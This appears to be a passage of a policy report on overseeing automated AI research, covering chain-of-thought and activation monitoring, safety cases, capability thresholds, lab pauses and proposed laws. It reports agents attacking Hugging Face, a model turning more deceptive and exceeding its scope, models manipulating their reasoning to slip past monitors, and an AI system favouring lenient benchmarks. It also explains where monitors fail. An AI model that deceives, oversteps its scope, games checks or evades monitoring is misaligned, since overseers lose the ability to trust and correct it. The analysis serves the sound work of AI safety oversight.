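People can also check how an agent behaves while it works. Reading its chain of thought has been especially useful for this, because a reasoning model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning if developers grade only its final answer. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users mainly so that the reasoning would not come under pressure to look good.

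OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls the method promising but warns that it misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes earlier models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning as reassuring.

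By September 2026 Pachocki was less comfortable with the method, and he gave three reasons why it was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, much of which developers have to supervise. They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They can also do much more than before without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki thinks researchers may overcome these problems, perhaps by combining the written reasoning with measurements of activity inside the model.

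OpenAI already uses a combination of this kind, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole session history. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

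Detection uses several stages because, as in reviewing papers, most alerts can be false when real problems are rare. Suppose a company runs 30,000 sessions a day and ten agents leave their scope. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other sessions will produce about 150 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alerts will be real. If a second stage keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about half of the alerts that reach a person will be real.

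A monitor can recognise that an agent is using somebody else's password, whatever the agent is studying. It is much harder to tell whether a strange experiment tests a good hypothesis, results from a misunderstanding or serves some other aim. The monitor can compare the experiment with the agent's assignment, but this is much less useful if the agent wrote the assignment itself.

### Arguing that a training run is safe

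*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities can appear at each level of capability and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

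OpenAI's guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures: avoid rewarding agents for gaming the score, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, attack the company's own sandboxes to find gaps, and store records where nobody can edit them. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Several senior managers should review the case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

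Another guideline, especially relevant to automated research, is that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model contributed to, such as training data it wrote or work it graded, so that they can undo its influence. Without records of these contributions, they might shut down the model but carry its mistakes into its successor.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before employees use a research model and before its release. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider internal use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes that fully implementing the training guidelines would be a huge improvement, though he isn't sure it would be enough.

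A safety case is easiest to write when people know what the system will do. Nobody can list in advance the experiments that an open-ended research system will run, so its safety case has to be based on what the system can access and how quickly people can intervene. OpenAI has moved toward this approach by training its frontier models without live internet access. A laboratory that lets an automated researcher order chemicals or rent computers would need a new safety argument for each kind of access.

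### Thresholds for inventive systems

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if a developer's protections are inadequate. The thresholds most relevant to innovator systems concern AI that speeds up AI research and AI that could help invent weapons.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made self-improvement a tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In the 2025 framework, a model was High if its effect was roughly that of giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical meant fully automated AI research, and one sign would be generational improvements taking a fifth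 of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also had a level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can replace a whole team of AI researchers. When a model reached an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review the response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra thinks the company has already reached. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Anthropic might therefore have passed the threshold in its own policy but not the one in OpenAI's.

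Measuring the speed of research progress gives a late warning. If a company has to observe several months of faster progress before it recognises the danger, the AI systems driving that progress will already have helped to build their successors. Tests of what a model can do give an earlier warning, but a model may do well on them and still contribute little to real research.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Testing is harder for novel weapons because experts can't check a model's answers against what they already know, as they can with known weapons, and nobody can responsibly build a novel weapon to see if it works. Evaluators have to rely on harmless substitute problems, so a low score on CB-2 tests is less reassuring than a low score on CB-1 tests.

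### What stopped during the pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed several parts of its research. A second breach in September led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic's later delay didn't follow any particular incident. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes what the company kept running. The main pauses were:

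| Pause | What stopped | What continued or came back first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | A more limited way to run code, then other work case by case |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run also stayed on hold | Smaller training runs and evaluations, with priority for safety work |
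| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, November to January | Initial training of its next model | Smaller internal research projects |

None of these pauses stopped AI research altogether. Restricting one model also frees chips for other models, unless the company leaves the chips idle or uses them for safety work. Outsiders could tell how much a pause slowed progress only if they could see how much computing each kind of research used before and during it.

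Pauses can also free staff for safety work. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. But it kept releasing products, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out earlier in November. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more deceptive and more likely to exceed its scope, was similarly limited. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to train future models from the same base.

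Before OpenAI resumed internal use of its long-running model, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. This test is a sensible minimum before ending a pause, but it can't show how well the safeguards will handle new kinds of misbehaviour, which are the main worry with an inventive system.

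OpenAI can now stop research jobs much faster. A central control can halt further output from a job within 35 seconds of an instruction, and research teams don't each have to build their own switch. Deciding to use it takes longer. Under the August rules, the monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A faster switch wouldn't have changed the June decision not to stop agents that were using a message board, but a rule that makes pausing the default might have.

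### Rules for everyone

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that the company didn't know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage for the most careful laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies have to slow capability improvements so that work to prevent risks can keep up. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already called in June for compulsory tests for several dangers, including automated research and development.

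His November essay goes further. As Mynavi News summarises it, he wants the law to require:

- risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- tests and audits by a government agency or a licensed outside organisation;
- independent evaluators inside the companies, with access close to an employee's;
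- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve the next generation;
- safety standards that rise with capability, with power for the authorities to block training or deployment.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. During those two weeks, a model that Anthropic considers safe to use internally can work on safety and security but not on making its successor more capable.

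The length of the wait matters. If every generation had to help build the next and all other work took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow about four. If testers need 12 weeks to find a subtle defect, a 90-day wait is long enough, but a 14-day or 60-day wait is not. The rule would also need to limit total improvement, or a company could avoid ever waiting by making many changes that are each too small to count as a major advance.

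OpenAI proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold. It wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can reliably monitor the model. Pachocki had called on 22 November for shared measures of progress and agreed improvements in monitoring before each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

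For the shared measure, OpenAI favours perplexity, used together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gives the right continuation a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a one in two chance has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity would therefore be a poor sole basis for a law, particularly for research agents, whose success depends heavily on reasoning and tools.

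At the start of December, Amodei's list and OpenAI's thresholds were still proposals. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. He published his list shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce its thresholds and what role governments would have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

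California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already set some transparency rules, and OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit them. The framework applies OpenAI's risk process to models released outside the company, but to internal models only in some cases, where the danger comes from the model getting around oversight. An automated researcher could do most of its work before any release, so Amodei's proposal to assess training and internal use would cover it much sooner.

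Companies still control most of what the public learns about progress towards recursive self-improvement. METR, for example, couldn't publish most of its best evidence from inside Anthropic. Evaluators with such access could do more if the law required companies to report certain figures to a regulator, even confidentially. The most useful figures would be how much of the research AI leads, how much computing it uses, and how fast capabilities are improving.

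### Asking for the question first

If a system also chose its research question, limits on access, computing power and time would probably be weakened least, because people can enforce them without understanding the research. A 90-day wait, for example, is the same length whether a person or the system proposed the project. Evaluators inside the company would also remain useful, since they could see what the system is running and which projects it has abandoned.

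Checks on results would be less dependable. Lean would still reject a bad proof, but a system that chooses its own questions also influences how its results are checked. If it is rewarded for results that pass, training will favour questions with easy or lenient checks. The AI Scientist-v2 has shown a milder version of this by tending to choose benchmarks on which existing methods score highly. People would need to choose the checker separately, or at least decide which checkers are acceptable for each field.

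Developers could recover some of the lost control by requiring the system to submit a short proposal before it starts. Anthropic's alignment agents already write down their methods before they see any results. A self-directed system could also state its question, the evidence that would prove its idea wrong, the computing power it expects to use and the computer systems it needs to access. If 1,000 agents each proposed one project a week and a person spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 250 hours a week, or six to seven full-time jobs. That is a small staff for a laboratory with 1,000 agents, though 15 minutes isn't long enough to catch every dangerous idea in an unfamiliar field.

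Good research often changes direction, so an agent that had to keep to its first proposal would miss some of the discoveries that make initiative valuable. A laboratory could give each project a small reserve for following up surprises, and require a new proposal before the agent spends more than that or asks for different access.
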